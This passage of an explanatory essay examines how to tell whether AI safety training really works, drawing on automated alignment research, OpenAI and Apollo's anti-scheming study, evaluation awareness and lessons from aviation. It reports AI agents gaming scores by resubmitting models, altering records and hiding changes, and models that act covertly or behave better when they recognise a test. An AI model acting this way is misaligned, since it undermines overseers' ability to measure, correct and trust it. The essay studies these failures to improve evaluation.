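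The original tests may also have become too narrow. After the progress on blackmail, a later study on Anthropic's research blog found AI agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabeling a transcript in new simulated workplaces. A zero on the old tests does not measure how often agents do these things.

### A direct test of training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared models before and after a single training method. The starting model was the same, so most of the differences between model generations could not affect the result. The paper's original title was bolder, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

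The researchers in the title are AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues gave them ten problems, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and got a score.

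The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 40 to 70 out of 100, for instance, closes half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each problem with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A method that caused a small loss could still pass, because a loss counted only if the margins of error before and after training did not overlap.

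For each problem, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods selected for further testing also reduced bad behavior in almost all of the longer simulated conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This is consistent with what Anthropic found when it trained models on situations like the blackmail tests.

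This is good evidence that the methods caused the improvements. The comparison with human researchers is much weaker. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers 20 percent. The 28 humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would still appear about 8 points better than average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

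Some agents tried to exploit this kind of luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating.

Chen and colleagues also used ablation on the team of agents, for the sycophancy problem. When the agents could not read each other's results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Without an initial review of the literature, it fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and they call the results suggestive. The two figures for the complete system, 23.3 and 29.4, differ by about as much as the apparent effect of sharing results. Unless those two figures come from different stages of the work, chance could explain that effect.

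In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The seven-point gap doesn't capture the full value of Anthropic's safety training, because Sonnet 5 worked directly toward the audit that produced the score and kept the best of more than 50 attempts, while the full training also has to deal with problems outside the audit.

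Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks can measure, but automated research is harder to trust when people have to judge the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that such research could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to cheat. Developers would then wrongly credit a technique with making a model safe.

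### Evaluation awareness

**Evaluation awareness** is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves. It affects both ablations and comparisons between model generations, because a technique may change how often the model recognizes a test.

The clearest evidence comes from *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with Apollo Research, which designs tests for hidden misbehavior. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, across more than 180 test situations. Separate researchers built these tests to differ from the training.

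| Test | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 32-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in conversations like those of real users | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

The training also made the models recognize tests more often. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning the models write out before acting. Removing remarks about being in a test led to more covert actions, and adding such remarks led to fewer. Part of the fall in covert actions could therefore come from better recognition of tests, which would not benefit ordinary users.

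After the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. Even if the trained model never acts covertly in a test it recognizes, recognition could explain the whole fall only if the model recognized at least 97 percent of the tests. If it recognized fewer, the training must also have changed its behavior in tests it did not recognize.

The smaller fall in realistic conversations is still a reason not to expect a 30-fold improvement in daily use. OpenAI cautions that it measured deception differently in those conversations, so the figures are not directly comparable, and that it doesn't fully understand why the fall was smaller. Another weakness of the covert-action tests is that a model that had learned to hide its deception better would produce the same low rate as one that had stopped deceiving. Terrain warning systems don't have this problem, because terrain does not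 adapt to them as a trained model may adapt to its tests.

Recognition of tests also increased during ordinary training to make models more capable, so a new generation could score better than the last even if its developer had added no safety technique. The outside summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview reports about 30 percent more evaluation awareness than in Opus 4.6, but attributes the increase more to how the model phrased its refusals than to a change in its reasoning.

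Such figures may be too low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. It adds that most of the AI evaluators are from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

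### An invented example

Suppose a developer introduces technique X in a new model. The old model misbehaves in 10 percent of tests and the new one in 2 percent. The developer also trains a version of the new model without X, which misbehaves in 4 percent. The developer then repeats all the tests in a way that keeps the models from recognizing that they are being tested.

| | Old model | New model without X | New model with X |
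|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Test recognition suppressed | 10% | 8% | 5% |

In the ordinary tests, the rate falls by 8 percentage points, and X accounts for 2 of them when we count it last. With recognition suppressed, the rate falls by only 5 points, but X's contribution rises to 3, so its share of the improvement goes from 25 to 60 percent.

The ordinary tests overstated the new model's safety and understated X's usefulness. Even without X, the new model behaved well in tests it recognized, which left less misbehavior for X to prevent. If the new model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, the table implies that it recognized half of the tests without X and 60 percent with X. X would then have improved the test results both by reducing misbehavior in unrecognized tests and by making the model recognize more tests, and only the first would help real users.

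The conclusion also depends on whether we use percentage points or ratios. X's effect grows from 2 points to 3, but as a ratio it shrinks from twofold (4 to 2 percent) to 1.6-fold (8 to 5 percent). X's share of the whole improvement still increases by ratio, because the whole improvement shrinks more, from fivefold to twofold.

The developer would need about 1,100 independent tests of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 4 and 2 percent. Even then, the difference might come from chance in the training rather than from X, because two training runs with the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. The developer can check for this by repeating the training, but not by running more tests on the same two models.

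### What each field can measure

In a counterfactual review of aviation accidents, experts have to guess whether a crew would have responded to a warning that never sounded. AI developers can run an experiment instead. They can estimate *r*\*, the rate without the technique, by training a second model without it, putting that model in the same situation a thousand times and counting the results. The main obstacle is the cost of repeating the full training of a large model, so developers often test smaller ones and assume that the results carry over.

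Aviation has much better information than the AI field does about what happens in service. Its definitions of an accident are fairly stable, and when statisticians disagree about a category such as undershoots, an outsider can recalculate the rate both ways. Misbehavior by an AI model has no similarly settled definition, as the disagreements among benchmarks show.

Aviation also counts flights, so its accident rates measure harm in actual use. A misbehavior rate of 2 percent in tests that deliberately provoke misbehavior doesn't mean that 2 percent of real conversations go wrong. To estimate the real rate, a developer would need to know how often users create similar situations and how the model behaves when they do. A count of reported AI incidents would cover real harm, but it could rise just because more people were using AI or reporting what went wrong.

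The third advantage is independent investigation. The NTSB neither builds nor operates the aircraft it investigates, and it has legal authority to examine the wreckage and recordings. AI developers often train the models, design the tests and publish the results themselves. Outside evaluators depend more on developers' cooperation. Apollo Research could read the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini only because OpenAI gave it limited access for the length of the project. Developers have also begun to test each other's models. Anthropic ran its behavioral audit on OpenAI's models and found concerning behavior in both companies' models, though nothing it considered extreme.

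Outsiders may also notice that everyone in a field is measuring the wrong thing. A reader commenting on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalls that aircraft flew into terrain while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. At Cali, the autopilot correctly turned toward the beacon the crew had selected by mistake. A test of whether it followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong. According to the commenter, it took researchers from outside engineering to explain how automation confuses pilots.

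### What a developer should publish

A developer that credits a technique with making its models safer should publish enough for an outsider to fill in the table from the invented example:

1. The results of the old and new models on the same version of the test, with the same tools. These should include the number of tests and failures as well as the percentage.
2. The results of the new model trained without the technique and otherwise unchanged, preferably from several training runs. If the developer used a smaller model for this, it should say so.
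3. How often each version recognized the tests, how the developer measured this, and the results with recognition suppressed.
4. Results on tests that played no part in the training or in the choice of technique, and an account of how closely the training data resembled the other tests.
5. Capability scores for each version, and how often it refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything will pass most tests of misuse.
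6. A list of the other changes between the old and new models, including filters and monitoring outside the model.

The developer should choose the main comparison before seeing the results. Chen and colleagues required their agents to write up each method before testing it, so that an agent could not change its explanation to suit the score.

Publishing the tests themselves is riskier, because later models may learn them from their training data. A developer could instead give the full tests to an outside evaluator such as AISI, along with access to the models trained with and without the technique. The evaluator could then repeat the comparison on situations the developer has never seen.
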